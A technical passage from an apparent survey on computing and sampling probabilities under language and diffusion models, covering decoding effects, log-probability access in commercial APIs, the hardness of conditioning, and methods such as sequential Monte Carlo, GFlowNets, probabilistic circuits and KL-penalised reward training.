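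They then tested GPT-2, an early language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. For events four tokens ahead, with a budget on the order of a thousand network calls, weighted sampling had a median error of 13%, compared with 82% for beam search. In a separate test on when a sentence would end, up to 30 tokens ahead, weighted sampling had one sixth of the variance of ordinary sampling for the same computation, so ordinary sampling would need about six times as many samples to match it. This saving is useful but small compared with the exponential growth in the number of possible futures. On the smaller datasets, the advantage also shrank as the horizon grew, until weighted sampling was little better than ordinary sampling.

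*On the Efficient Marginalization of Probabilistic Sequence Models* (Boyd, 2024) extends the approach to events in continuous time, and to records in which some types of event went unobserved for a while. All of these methods require us to define the event by which tokens or event types may occur at each step. We can define "the sentence ends" this way, but not "the advice is dangerous". To estimate the probability of dangerous advice, we would generate whole continuations, have a person or another model judge each one, and count the results, which again takes more computation.

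### Answers after a reasoning trace

Many current models write out a long chain of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. If x is the question, z a trace and a the answer, then

p(a | x) = Σ p(z | x) p(a | x, z),

where the sum is over every possible trace. The token probabilities of the final answer give only p(a | x, z), for the one trace that the model happened to generate. This is often close to 1, because the trace usually ends by stating the answer, and the model then only has to copy it.

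Suppose 70% of a model's reasoning traces on an arithmetic question conclude that the answer is 12, and 30% conclude that it is 15. After each trace, the model gives that trace's conclusion probability 0.99 and the other number 0.01. A user who sees one response and its token probabilities finds 99% for the trace's conclusion, whether that is 12 or 15. Averaged over traces, the probability that the model answers 12 is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 70%.

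We can estimate this probability by sampling several traces and either counting how often the final answer is 12 or averaging p(12 | x, z) over the traces. Averaging removes the randomness of the last step, but nearly all the randomness is in the traces. In this example, averaging reduces the variance per sample only from 0.212 to 0.202, and with 20 traces the standard error is about 10 percentage points for both methods.

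We average probabilities rather than their logarithms. Averaging the logarithms, as an ELBO does, gives a lower bound of only 0.25 in the example, because the traces that lead elsewhere sharply lower the average.

Each sample also takes more computation than it used to. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, a trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Estimating one probability from a hundred traces of 10,000 tokens each takes a million tokens, and the estimate has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. This approach is impractical for an answer that the model gives once in a million attempts, unless some method can find the rare traces that lead to it.

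### How decoding changes the distribution

A *decoding* rule turns a model's probabilities into text. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, takes the most probable token at every step, but can miss the most probable text. Suppose a model can produce only "red fox" and "red deer", with probability 0.3 each, and "grey wolf", with probability 0.4. The first word is "red" with probability 0.6, so greedy decoding starts with "red" and misses "grey wolf", the most probable text.

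*Temperature* adjusts how random the choices are. It raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the model unchanged, and lower values favour the more probable tokens. It is tempting to assume that they also favour the more probable texts. In the example they do the opposite, because the rule works one token at a time:

| Text | Model | Temperature 0.5 at each token | Temperature 0.5 on whole texts |
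|---|---|---|---|
| red fox | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| red deer | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| grey wolf | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.47 |

Computing the last column would require a sum over every possible text, so ordinary samplers don't use it. The effect can also change the meaning of the answer. If the four wordings in the earlier example start with different tokens, greedy decoding always answers "Lyon", although most samples at temperature 1 would mean Paris.

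Another common rule, top-p or *nucleus sampling*, removes the least probable tokens. Google's *Generate content with the Gemini API* gives the example of tokens A, B and C with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With top-p set to 0.5, the sampler chooses between A and B and never produces C. At temperature 1, A then has probability 0.6 and B 0.4.

Small cuts add up over a long text. If a rule removes the least probable 2% of the probability at each of 100 steps, only 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, of the texts that the full model would write remain possible, and the rest have probability zero under the sampler that users see. A text written by a person will often contain at least one removed token, so two hypotheses could both give it a likelihood of zero, as two GANs would.

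Someone with the full list of token probabilities can still score a text under temperature or top-p in one pass, by applying the same rule at each step. This doesn't work for rules that compare complete texts. Suppose a service generates eight answers and returns the one that a second model rates highest. If the highest-rated of all possible answers has probability 0.1, the service returns it with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. For an answer with a middling rating, we would also need the probability that a random answer gets a lower rating, which is another sum over texts.

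### The probability that a statement is true

The probability of a statement under a language model is the probability that the model will produce it. This can be very different from the probability that the statement is true. Boyd and colleagues likewise caution that their estimates describe the model's distribution, not the process that produced the data.

Pretraining teaches a model to predict how documents continue. If 70% of the documents that answer some question repeat a common mistake, a perfect predictor gives the mistake probability 0.7, and more documents of the same kind will not change this. The probabilities also depend on context, so a good predictor gives a talking wolf a high probability after the opening of a fairy tale. We can ask the model whether a statement is true and read off the probability of "yes", but this is also the probability of a string. The model is calibrated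 if this probability matches how often such statements are true, and we can only find that out by checking the model against known answers.

*Post-training*, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, changes what the probabilities represent. Suppose the model's preferred answer is right for 60% of a group of questions, and nothing in the questions shows which ones. Pretraining on accurate texts pushes the probability of that answer towards 0.6, because the average of −log p is lowest there. Suppose the same model is then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Always giving the preferred answer earns 0.6 on average, and any mixture of answers earns less. The best policy therefore gives the preferred answer probability 1, even though it is still right only 60% of the time.

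Developers often reduce this effect by adding a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. With a penalty of strength 0.1, the optimal odds are 1.5 (the original odds) times e^((0.6 − 0.4)/0.1), or about 11 to 1. That is a probability of 92%, still far from 60%.

Post-training can improve the answers at the same time. If graders reward correct answers, the common mistake in 70% of documents may almost disappear. The most probable answer is then right more often, but its probability is a worse guide to how often it is right. Rewards can also favour one style of wording, which moves probability between strings that state the same facts. The scores of a post-trained model are therefore a doubtful source of likelihoods for Bayes' rule, even when they are exact.

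### Which services return token probabilities

All of these calculations require the token probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer has them for every token in the vocabulary. The leading commercial services return much less, and newer models often return only text.

OpenAI's *Create chat completion* describes a setting that returns the log-probability of each output token, along with up to 20 of the most probable alternatives at each position. It notes that support varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. On the company's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message for the GPT-5 series saying that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user who wanted log-probabilities to measure confidence in classification labels could get them from GPT-5.1 with reasoning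 switched off, but received an empty list after requiring the answer to follow a fixed format. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject requests to switch reasoning off, so they return no token probabilities if the restriction on reasoning still applies.

Google has also restricted access to token probabilities. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced them for Gemini models in July 2025 as a way to see why a model chose one word over another. About a year later, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned them but Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not. According to a reply in the thread, this is intended and applies to all 3.X models. Another user reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that they had worked with preview versions of Gemini 3 until the requests began to fail.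 Google still lists the settings in its reference without naming any models that lack them, so support in Gemini 4 is unclear.

Anthropic's compatibility layer lets programs written for OpenAI's service use Claude models. *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists both log-probability settings as "Ignored", so a program that requests log-probabilities gets an ordinary text answer without them.

Even OpenAI's setting covers only tokens that the model has just generated, so a user can't submit a finished text, such as a witness statement, and get its score. The user could instead supply the text piece by piece and look up each next token among the 20 alternatives. This takes one request per token and fails at the first token outside the top 20, and such tokens would be the most surprising part of the evidence.

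Without token probabilities, users can only estimate probabilities by counting samples. Estimating the probability of a yes/no answer to within 1 percentage point takes up to 2,500 samples. OpenAI's API reference allows up to 128 answers per request, so 20 requests could be enough where a model supports this. Anthropic's compatibility layer allows one answer per request. These estimates describe the output of the service's decoding rule, not the underlying model, and they are zero for almost any specific long text because it never appears in the samples.

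## Conditioning a trained model on evidence

To use a language model as a Bayesian prior, we need the distribution of everything else given what we have observed. The model can easily sample from this distribution when the evidence is the opening of a text, because it only has to continue the text. But evidence often comes in the middle or at the end, like the surviving lines of a damaged letter or the outcome of a chain of events. Sampling from the posterior may then be infeasible, even if the model represents the joint distribution perfectly and we have full access to its token probabilities.

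### Evidence about how a text ends

Pachet and Roy (2026) prove this for autoregressive models in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, with evidence as simple as the length of the text. In a small version of their construction, a model writes two fair random bits, a and b. It then ends the text if a or b is 1, and otherwise writes an extra symbol first. The texts of length two are therefore 01, 10 and 11, each with probability 1/4. Given that the length is two, these three are equally likely, and a is 1 in two of them, so a = 1 has probability 2/3.

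A common shortcut generates from left to right and blocks only the tokens that would make the required ending impossible. It draws a as usual, because either value can still meet the condition, and then sets b to 1 whenever a is 0. Every sample meets the condition, but a is 1 with probability 1/2 instead of 2/3. The error can be much larger. Suppose the model writes ten bits and ends at once if the first bit is 1 or if all the other nine are. Of the 513 texts that end at once, 512 start with 1, so the first bit should be 1 with probability 99.8%, but the shortcut still makes it 1 with probability 50%.

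An exact sampler has to look ahead. As *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) sets out, Bayes' rule gives the distribution of the next token as

p(token | text so far, evidence) ∝ p(token | text so far) × p(evidence | text so far, token).

In the two-bit example, the last factor is 1 after a = 1 and 1/2 after a = 0, which gives the correct odds of 2 to 1.

Computing this lookahead factor is intractable in general. Pachet and Roy replace "a or b" with an arbitrary logical formula on m variables. The model generates m fair bits and ends at once if they satisfy the formula. Each token probability is easy to compute, and so is the score of any complete text. But the probability of ending at once is the number of solutions divided by 2ᵐ, so computing it exactly is #P-hard. Unlike the OR-gate circuits, which were hard to score, this model is hard only when computing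 marginals and conditionals.

Sampling from this posterior is also hard. Any sample is a solution to the formula, so a fast conditional sampler could decide whether a solution exists, which is an NP-complete problem. Pachet and Roy conclude that finding the single most probable text is NP-hard too. When the bits don't satisfy the formula, the model picks one of two extra symbols at random, which halves the probability of each resulting text, so the most probable text contains a solution if there is one.

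The difficulty arises because a language model's predictions can depend on the whole text so far. For a Markov chain, the same question about length could be answered quickly. Pachet and Roy extend the result to lines with an exact number of syllables and to filling a gap between a fixed beginning and ending.

They conclude that practical systems for such tasks have a "hidden bias" relative to the model's true conditional distribution. They seem wrong to include rejection sampling, which is exact if it runs until a text meets the condition, though that can take too long. A model trained separately to fill gaps does differ from the original model's conditional, but it could describe real text just as well. The bias matters most when someone wants the posterior of one particular model. The theorem concerns the worst case, and real language models are not built around hard formulas, so many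 everyday queries may be easier.

### Diffusion posteriors that nobody can sample

Diffusion models have a similar problem. Let x be an image and y a set of m measurements, each a weighted sum of pixel values plus Gaussian noise. Filling in missing pixels, sharpening a low-resolution photograph and reconstructing an MRI scan are all problems of this form. The likelihood p(y | x) is a known Gaussian, and a diffusion model supplies the prior p(x).

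Gupta, Jalal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* that even approximate sampling from some of these posteriors takes superpolynomial time, although sampling from the prior takes only polynomial time. The proof assumes that *one-way functions* exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to invert for a typical output, and most of cryptography depends on them.

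The basic idea is to use a prior over pairs (s, f(s)), where s is a random string of bits and f is a one-way function. We can easily sample a pair by drawing s and computing f(s). Scoring a pair is also easy, because we can apply f to the first half and check whether the result matches the second. But if the measurements reveal only the second half, sampling from the posterior requires inverting f, because each sample has to include a string s that produces that half.

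This simple version leaves a gap in the proof. A diffusion model needs the score function at every noise level, and that function might be intractable at intermediate levels, where many pairs blur together. Gupta and colleagues therefore encode each bit of f(s) in a coordinate that takes finely spaced values. For one value of the bit, the coordinate is a multiple of a small spacing, and for the other, the multiples shift by half a spacing. Heavy noise blurs both sets of values into the same bell curve, so the network can approximate the score function without f(s). Under light noise, the first half of x still reveals s, and the network can compute f(s) from it. A polynomial-size network can therefore approximate the score function at every noise level, which means the difficulty lies entirely in conditioning.

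Rejection sampling works on these posteriors, but slowly. If the measurement noise has standard deviation β, a generated image matches one measurement to within the noise with probability of order β, and all m measurements with probability of order βᵐ. With β = 0.1 and 20 measurements, roughly one image in 10²⁰ matches. Gupta and colleagues show that no general method can do much better if some one-way functions take exponential time to invert. In their hard example, the time must grow exponentially with m, and the exponent for rejection sampling is larger than the one in this lower bound by a factor of only about log log d, where d is the number of dimensions.

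None of this shows that restoring ordinary photographs is hard. Gupta and colleagues point out that people use approximate methods every day with decent results, but leave open why these methods work. *Posterior Sampling by Combining Diffusion Models with Annealed Langevin Dynamics* (Xun, Gupta and Price, 2025) offers a partial explanation: a rough first guess can remove the difficulty. In a simplified version of the hard example, every outcome lies close to a corner of a cube, where each coordinate is 0 or 1. Different corners are at least 1 apart, so a guess within 1/3 of the truth identifies the right corner without any need to invert f.

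More generally, Xun and colleagues prove that posterior sampling takes polynomial time if we have such a guess, the learned score functions are accurate enough, and the prior is nearly *log-concave* around the guess. A density is log-concave if its logarithm never curves upwards, which rules out separate peaks. For an MRI scan, older reconstruction methods could supply the guess. Xun and colleagues expect real images to behave much better than the hard example, but no one has proved that real images meet this condition.

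The difficulty can also come from the evidence rather than the prior. *Efficient Approximate Posterior Sampling with Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo* (2025) describes a hardness result by Bruna and Han in which the prior is uniform over the corners of a cube. It also explains that sampling correctly within any small neighbourhood can be feasible even when there is no accurate way to combine the neighbourhoods. Suppose a scan is compatible with two different images, with posterior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A method could produce perfect examples of both but produce them equally often. That is harmless when restoring a holiday photograph, but not when one image shows a tumour and the doctor wants to know how likely it is.

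### Guidance by the gradient of the likelihood

The most common approximations for images add the evidence to the score function. Taking the gradient of the logarithm of Bayes' rule removes the marginal p(y), because it doesn't depend on x:

∇ log p(x | y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y | x).

For a clean image, both terms on the right are easy to compute. *Langevin dynamics* repeatedly moves x a little in this direction and adds a little random noise. With exact gradients and tiny steps, its long-run distribution is the posterior. However, it can take exponential time to move between separate peaks, and errors in the learned score function can make the samples inaccurate.

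A diffusion sampler avoids the slow movement between peaks by starting from noise, but it needs the likelihood of y given a noisy image x_t. This is the likelihood of y given a clean image, averaged over every clean image that x_t could have come from. *Diffusion posterior sampling* (DPS) replaces this average with the likelihood of y given the mean of those clean images.

The replacement can cause large errors. Suppose a pixel is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and we measure it as 1 with noise of standard deviation 0.5. Suppose also that the sampler's current version of the pixel, which has added noise of variance 1, is 0. The mean clean value is then also 0, which the pixel never takes. DPS gives a likelihood gradient of 4, which has the right sign, but the correct gradient is almost exactly 1. When several reconstructions are plausible, such errors can change how often each one is sampled.

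To fill in missing pixels, another method overwrites the known pixels at every step with suitably noised copies of their true values. Gupta and colleagues note that this method also only approximates the posterior.

### Importance weights and Boltzmann generators

If we can score the samples that a flawed method produces, we can correct for its errors by weighting them. The importance weight of a sample is its target density divided by q(x), the density with which the sampler produces it. We need to know the target density only up to a constant factor. In the two-bit example, the target is proportional to the model's probability, which is 1/4 for each text that ends at once. The shortcut produces 01 with probability 1/2 and the other two with probability 1/4 each, so 01 has weight 1/2 and the others have weight 1. Among 100 samples, about 50 have a = 1, with a total weight of 50, and about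 50 have a = 0, with a total weight of 25. The weighted share with a = 1 is 50/75, or 2/3, which is the correct value.

The average weight is 0.75, which is the probability of ending at once. In general, the average weight is an unbiased estimate of the probability of the evidence, which we need to compare models using Bayes' rule.

Chemists use this correction in *Boltzmann generators*, which Noé and colleagues introduced in 2019. Physics gives the probability of an arrangement x of a molecule's atoms as proportional to exp(−E(x)), where E is the energy in suitable units. This target is easy to score up to a constant but hard to sample. A Boltzmann generator is a generative model trained on whatever imperfect samples are available, and each of its outputs gets the weight

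w(x) = exp(−E(x)) / q(x).

Suppose a molecule has two shapes, A and B, and exp(−E) is 9 for A and 1 for B, so the molecule should spend 90% of its time in shape A. A flawed generator produces A only 20% of the time. Dividing exp(−E) by the generator's probability q gives weights of 9/0.2 = 45 for A and 1/0.8 = 1.25 for B. Among 100 samples, the 20 A's have a total weight of 900 and the 80 B's a total of 100, so A has the correct 90% of the weight. Someone who knew the energies but not q could weight the samples only by 9 and 1, and would estimate A's share as 180/260, or 69%.

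With only two shapes, we could estimate q by counting samples. But the coordinates of real molecules are continuous, so no arrangement appears twice, and the model has to compute q. A GAN might produce equally good samples, but we couldn't correct them this way because a GAN doesn't compute q.

Even when q is available, the correction can't restore a shape that the generator never produces, and when the generator rarely produces an important shape, a few samples carry most of the weight. Errors in log q also pass directly into the weights. Computing q accurately has been slow, so OuYang and colleagues developed faster likelihood flow maps. Their method was 100 times faster than FALCON, a comparable generator that takes few steps but must compute a full volume change for each density.

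The same correction works for a Bayesian posterior, with the prior times the likelihood in place of exp(−E(x)). It requires scoring the hypothesis under the prior, the evidence under the hypothesis, and the sample under the sampler that produced it.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Weighting only complete texts wastes computation on those that went wrong early. *Sequential Monte Carlo* (SMC) generates many texts in parallel and repeatedly drops the unpromising ones. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, train a network to judge which ones are promising. In its simplest form, the method works as follows:

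1. Start K copies of the prompt, called particles, and let the model add one token to each.
2. For each particle, estimate the lookahead, which is the probability that a text with this beginning will go on to match the evidence. The particle's weight is the new estimate divided by the previous one.
3. Draw K particles from the current set, with replacement and in proportion to their weights, so that promising texts multiply and others disappear.
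4. Repeat for each token. At the last token, use the actual evidence in place of the estimate.

With 300 particles in the two-bit example, about 150 start with each value of a. The correct lookahead is 1 after a = 1 and 1/2 after a = 0. Step 3 therefore draws about 200 particles with a = 1 and about 100 with a = 0, which is already the right ratio.

Computing the lookahead exactly is the #P-hard problem described earlier, so the network only approximates it. The product of the average weights from all the steps is still an unbiased estimate of the probability of the evidence, no matter how poor the lookahead is, but a poor lookahead makes the estimate noisy, and the method then needs more particles. Gupta and colleagues' theorem also applies to SMC, so no polynomial number of particles is enough for their hard posteriors.

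Zhao and colleagues also found a way to check the result. As with annealed importance sampling, the logarithm of the estimate gives a lower bound. If we have one exact posterior sample, we can get an upper bound by keeping that sample among the particles throughout. When the two bounds are close, the samples must be close to the posterior.

One test used a small model that normally writes stories for children and conditioned it on a classifier giving the story more than a 99% chance of being toxic. Rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts to find such a story, and weighting complete stories from the model usually found none. Resampling with the learned lookahead eventually brought the two bounds together, and using the lookahead to choose each token did so with orders of magnitude fewer particles.

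Detailed evidence was much harder to condition on. In another test, the method had to fill in the first 15 tokens of a story given the next 10. Exact posterior samples are easy to get here, because when the model generates 25 tokens, the first 15 are an exact posterior sample given the last 10. Zhao and colleagues measured the KL divergence from the posterior to their sampler, without resampling. It was 0.47 nats for writing one-star reviews but 8.87 nats for filling in the 15 tokens, which means the sampler's probability for a typical posterior sample was about 7,000 times too low. The best of the six training methods they compared reduced this to 4.90 nats, or a factor of about 130. These were small models, and the evidence came from the model itself. Real evidence may be less typical, and it doesn't come with an exact posterior sample for the upper bound.

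*Sampling for Quality* (2026) estimates the lookahead during generation, so no extra network needs training. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) applies SMC to yes/no constraints on grammar. For hard constraints of this kind, *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) keeps the sampling exact and tries to make it more efficient, for example when a language model must write many different test files for a database program.

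### Markov chains with an estimated likelihood

An unbiased estimate of the likelihood, such as the one SMC provides, is enough for a Markov chain to sample from the exact posterior. Andrieu and Roberts (2009) analysed this result in *The pseudo-marginal approach for efficient Monte Carlo computations*.

The standard *Metropolis–Hastings* algorithm moves between hypotheses. At each step it proposes a new hypothesis and divides the new hypothesis's prior times likelihood by the current one's. It moves if this ratio is at least 1, and otherwise moves with probability equal to the ratio. (This rule assumes that each proposal is as likely as its reverse.) Over time, the algorithm visits each hypothesis in proportion to its posterior probability. The *pseudo-marginal* algorithm replaces each likelihood with an estimate, which must never be negative and must be right on average. It keeps the estimate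 for the current hypothesis until it moves, instead of drawing a new one at each step.

Suppose hypotheses A and B have equal priors and likelihoods of 0.2 and 0.1, so the posterior probability of A is 2/3. We know B's likelihood exactly, but our estimate for A is either 0 or 0.4, with equal probability. The chain always proposes the other hypothesis. From B, it moves to A if the estimate is 0.4, which happens half the time. At A, it keeps that estimate and moves back with probability 0.1/0.4 = 1/4. It is twice as likely to leave B as to leave A, so it spends 2/3 of its time at A, matching the posterior. If we drew a new estimate for A at every step, the chain would spend only 44% of its time there.

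*Efficient implementation of Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2012) explains why a chain that uses estimated likelihoods can still sample from the exact posterior. We can treat the random numbers behind each estimate as part of the chain's state, so that the chain samples hypotheses and random numbers jointly, in proportion to the prior times the estimated likelihood. Because the estimate is unbiased, averaging over the random numbers gives the true likelihood, and so the hypotheses follow the exact posterior.

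The estimate has to be unbiased for the likelihood itself. Annealed importance sampling and SMC meet this requirement, but an ELBO and the exponential of a log-likelihood computed with Hutchinson's estimator do not. For a simulator with discrete outputs, the share of runs that match the data is an unbiased estimate of the likelihood, so a model that can only sample supports exact Bayesian inference in principle.

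In practice, the noise slows the chain down. After an overestimate, the chain can stay at one hypothesis for a long time, and if nearly every estimate is zero, it hardly moves. *A practical guide to pseudo-marginal methods for computational inference in systems biology* (2019) notes that more samples per estimate reduce the noise but take more computation. For a simulator and detailed data, reducing the noise enough takes billions of runs, as rejection sampling does.

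### Training a network to sample the posterior

SMC and Markov chains start again for each new piece of evidence. Amortised inference instead trains a network to produce posterior samples directly. *Generative flow networks*, or GFlowNets, are one way to do this for discrete objects such as texts and graphs. A GFlowNet builds an object piece by piece, and is trained to make its probability of producing each object proportional to that object's reward, a given positive number. GFlowNets are not normalizing flows, despite the similar name.

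*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain et al., 2023) uses a language model's own probabilities as the reward. In one example, a sentence is missing between "The cat was hungry" and "Now the cat is sleepy, not hungry". Sampling the missing sentence from the posterior is intractable, but scoring the whole text with any given sentence in the middle takes one pass through the model. That score is proportional to the sentence's posterior probability, so it can serve as the reward.

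Training uses the fact that, for a correct sampler, the reward divided by the sampler's probability is the same for every object. In the two-bit example, the shortcut's ratio is 1/2 for the text 01 and 1 for 10 and 11. A loss that penalises such differences would push the sampler to produce 01 less often. Hu and colleagues use a loss that makes this kind of comparison between beginnings of the same text. The ratio is also the importance weight. Since the trained sampler is an autoregressive model that can score its outputs, we can use the weights to correct its remaining errors.

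Hu and colleagues tested the method on a case with a known answer, in which a 6-billion-parameter model had to write a uniformly random integer between 0 and 100. Training reduced the KL divergence between the model's distribution and the uniform distribution from 3.37 nats to about 0.0001. They also trained models to sample reasoning traces that lead to correct answers. With ten labelled examples, this raised accuracy at telling subjective from objective sentences by 10.9 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning. The gain shows that the samples are useful, but it doesn't measure how close they are to the true posterior.

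*Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, 2024) applies the approach to causal graphs, which show which variables influence others. Ten variables have about 4 × 10¹⁸ possible graphs, and several may explain the data equally well. A posterior over graphs represents this uncertainty, which is lost when a method returns only the best graph.

*Risk-Sensitive Reward Composition for Conditional GFlowNets* (Ribeiro dos Santos and Pöhner, 2026) measured how much accuracy is lost through amortisation, which means training one network for a whole family of target distributions. The main comparison used artificial problems with at most 65,536 possible objects, few enough to compute every error exactly. For the same computation, the amortised network's errors were 1.4 to 3.4 times as large as those of networks trained for a single target. Training also settled on a degenerate solution when most objects had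 exactly the same tiny reward and the network learned only from its own samples. Adding training examples from any other source prevented this. The same failure could occur with a Bayesian posterior if nearly all hypotheses explain the evidence equally badly.

### Models built for any conditional

Another option is to train one network from the start to predict each variable given any subset of the others. *Training and Inference on Any-Order Autoregressive Models the Right Way* (Shih, Sadigh and Ermon, 2022) describes these *any-order models*. To score partial evidence, we choose an order that starts with the observed variables and multiply the predicted probabilities for those variables only. To sample the rest, we continue in the same order.

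With N variables there are N × 2ᴺ⁻¹ such predictions, and a network of limited size can't learn all of them well. They also overlap, so different orders can give different probabilities for the same object, as in the masked language models discussed earlier. Shih and colleagues reduce the overlap by fixing one order for each subset of variables. With four variables, the network has 15 predictions to learn instead of 32, and it can still compute any marginal. Their method achieved the best likelihoods at the time for arbitrary conditionals on text, small images and tables of continuous data.

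Masked diffusion language models have the same ability, and *From Interface to Inference* (2026) describes them as having learned the posterior of any masked position. But they predict each position separately. If two blanks should read "hot summer" or "cold winter" with equal probability, filling both at once gives "hot winter" a quarter of the time. Filling them one at a time avoids this but takes longer. In *Reviving Any-Subset Autoregressive Models with Principled Parallel Sampling and Speculative Decoding*, Guo and Ermon (2025) let an any-order model draft several tokens at once, score the draft jointly, and reject some tokens so that the output follows the joint distribution exactly. This never takes more network calls than there are tokens to fill. Their 110-million-parameter model was the best of those with fewer than 200 million parameters on standard gap-filling tests.

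*Autoregressive Models Rival Diffusion Models at ANY-ORDER Generation* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reported that an any-order model did better than diffusion language models at answering questions and filling gaps in stories. These tests measure answer quality, which could be high even if the model's conditional distributions contradict each other.

Pachet and Roy's theorem still applies to any-order training. If a distribution's conditionals are #P-hard to compute, a network that answers every query quickly can't get them all exactly right. It learns either approximate conditionals or a different distribution whose conditionals are easier to compute. It also accepts only evidence about particular positions, so it can't directly condition on "this line has twelve syllables".

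Probabilistic circuits do give exact answers, and all of these answers come from a single joint distribution. For example, a small circuit might represent

p(x, y) = 0.5 A(x) B(y) + 0.5 C(x) D(y),

where A, B, C and D are simple distributions. To leave y open, we replace B(y) and D(y) with 1, which gives p(x) = 0.5 A(x) + 0.5 C(x). The same replacement works in a circuit with millions of nodes, because the parts of each product have no variables in common. A conditional is the ratio of two such evaluations.

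This convenience limits what circuits can represent. *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies two reasons circuits lag behind transformers, the networks used in most language models. One is that a circuit's prediction for the next token is a weighted average of a fixed set of distributions. With 128 distributions and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, at most 128 tokens could get a probability of 90% or more, although real text often makes the next token nearly certain. The other is that the way the usual circuits combine groups of variables is fixed in advance, while a transformer can combine different earlier words for different texts.

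In the experiments, replacing the weighted average with a transformer's output layer made a simple circuit perform as well as a two-layer transformer on a small collection of news text, but the circuit still did worse on a larger set of Wikipedia articles. The modified model also seems to lose the exact marginals, because its joint distribution no longer has the form of a circuit.

A circuit can instead assist a stronger model. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* uses a hidden Markov model, a simple kind of circuit, to estimate the lookahead while a language model supplies the token probabilities. *Breaking the Factorization Barrier in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) addresses the "hot winter" problem by multiplying a diffusion language model's separate predictions by a circuit that represents how the tokens depend on each other. It also cites earlier work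 that used circuits to guide image diffusion models in filling in missing pixels. The circuit's answers are exact only for its own distribution, so its lookahead is still an approximation for the language model. Importance weights can correct the difference, but only if both models can score the text.

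## Reward training without an exact likelihood

Reward training, the reinforcement learning used in post-training, is another way to condition a model. If developers penalize the model for moving away from the original, the ideal result is a Bayesian posterior with the original model as the prior. The usual training algorithms need log-likelihoods, which take too much computation to calculate exactly for diffusion models.

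### The reward as evidence

Let p₀ be the original model, r(x) the reward for output x, and β the strength of the penalty. Training looks for the distribution p that maximises

J(p) = E_p[r(x)] − β KL(p ‖ p₀).

The solution is

p*(x) = p₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. As the short proof in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) shows, substituting p* into the objective gives J(p) = β log Z − β KL(p ‖ p*). The first term doesn't depend on p, and the second is largest when p equals p*.

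This has the form of Bayes' rule, with exp(r/β) in place of the likelihood. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the evidence as the statement that the output is optimal. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With β = 0.5, the evidence favours correct answers by e², or about 7.4 to 1, and the posterior probability of a correct answer is 65%. That probability is 99.98% with β = 0.1 and only 23% with β = 5.

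Rejection sampling can draw from this posterior without any training. With β = 0.5, we keep every correct answer and keep each wrong one with probability e⁻², which takes about three attempts per accepted answer. If only one answer in a million were correct, each accepted answer would take several attempts and would nearly always be wrong. A smaller β would make more of the accepted answers correct, but each could take up to a million attempts. Training amortises this search, so that we don't have to repeat it for every sample.

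Real training only approximates the posterior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often differs little in effect from stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from the original.

### Where training needs log-likelihoods

A *policy gradient* estimates how a small change to the network's weights would change the average reward. Since ∇p(x) = p(x) ∇log p(x),

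∇E[r(x)] = E[r(x) ∇log p(x)],

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, not the data as in the score function. Training samples several answers to the same question and typically replaces each reward with an *advantage*, the reward minus the group's average. It then raises the log-likelihood of answers with positive advantages and lowers that of the others.

Reward training also uses log-likelihoods in importance weights and the KL penalty. Developers often make several updates with one batch of answers, so the answers come from a slightly older model p_old. The importance weight p(x)/p_old(x) corrects for this, and the common algorithms PPO and GRPO limit its effect when it is too far from 1. The KL penalty is the average of log(p(x)/p₀(x)) over the model's own outputs.

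An autoregressive model computes all of these log-likelihoods in one pass per answer. Training a diffusion model this way would require the long calculations described earlier for every output in every batch, either a sum over orders for masked text or an ODE solution for an image.

### Penalties on a lower bound

Many methods therefore replace the log-likelihood with the ELBO, which they estimate from a few randomly masked copies of the answer. This works only for raising likelihoods, because the ELBO is a lower bound on the log-likelihood. If training raises the ELBO of a good answer to −9, the answer's log-likelihood is at least −9.

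Training can lower the ELBO of a bad answer without making that answer less likely, because the ELBO is only a lower bound on the log-likelihood. Suppose a wrong answer has a log-likelihood of −10 and an ELBO of −12. Training could lower the ELBO to −20 while the log-likelihood stays at −10. The training objective would improve by 8 nats per unit of penalty, but the model would give the wrong answer as often as before.

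The earlier two-token text shows how this can happen. Its probability is 0.2 when generated in one order and 0.05 in the other. If training lowers the second probability to 0.0005, the ELBO drops from log 0.1 to log 0.01, but the likelihood under random order drops only from 0.125 to 0.10. A sampler that always uses the first order still produces the text with probability 0.2.

*SPG*, from October 2025, adds the upper bound described earlier:

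1. Sample a group of answers and compute their advantages.
2. For answers with positive advantages, raise the lower bound.
3. For answers with negative advantages, lower the upper bound.

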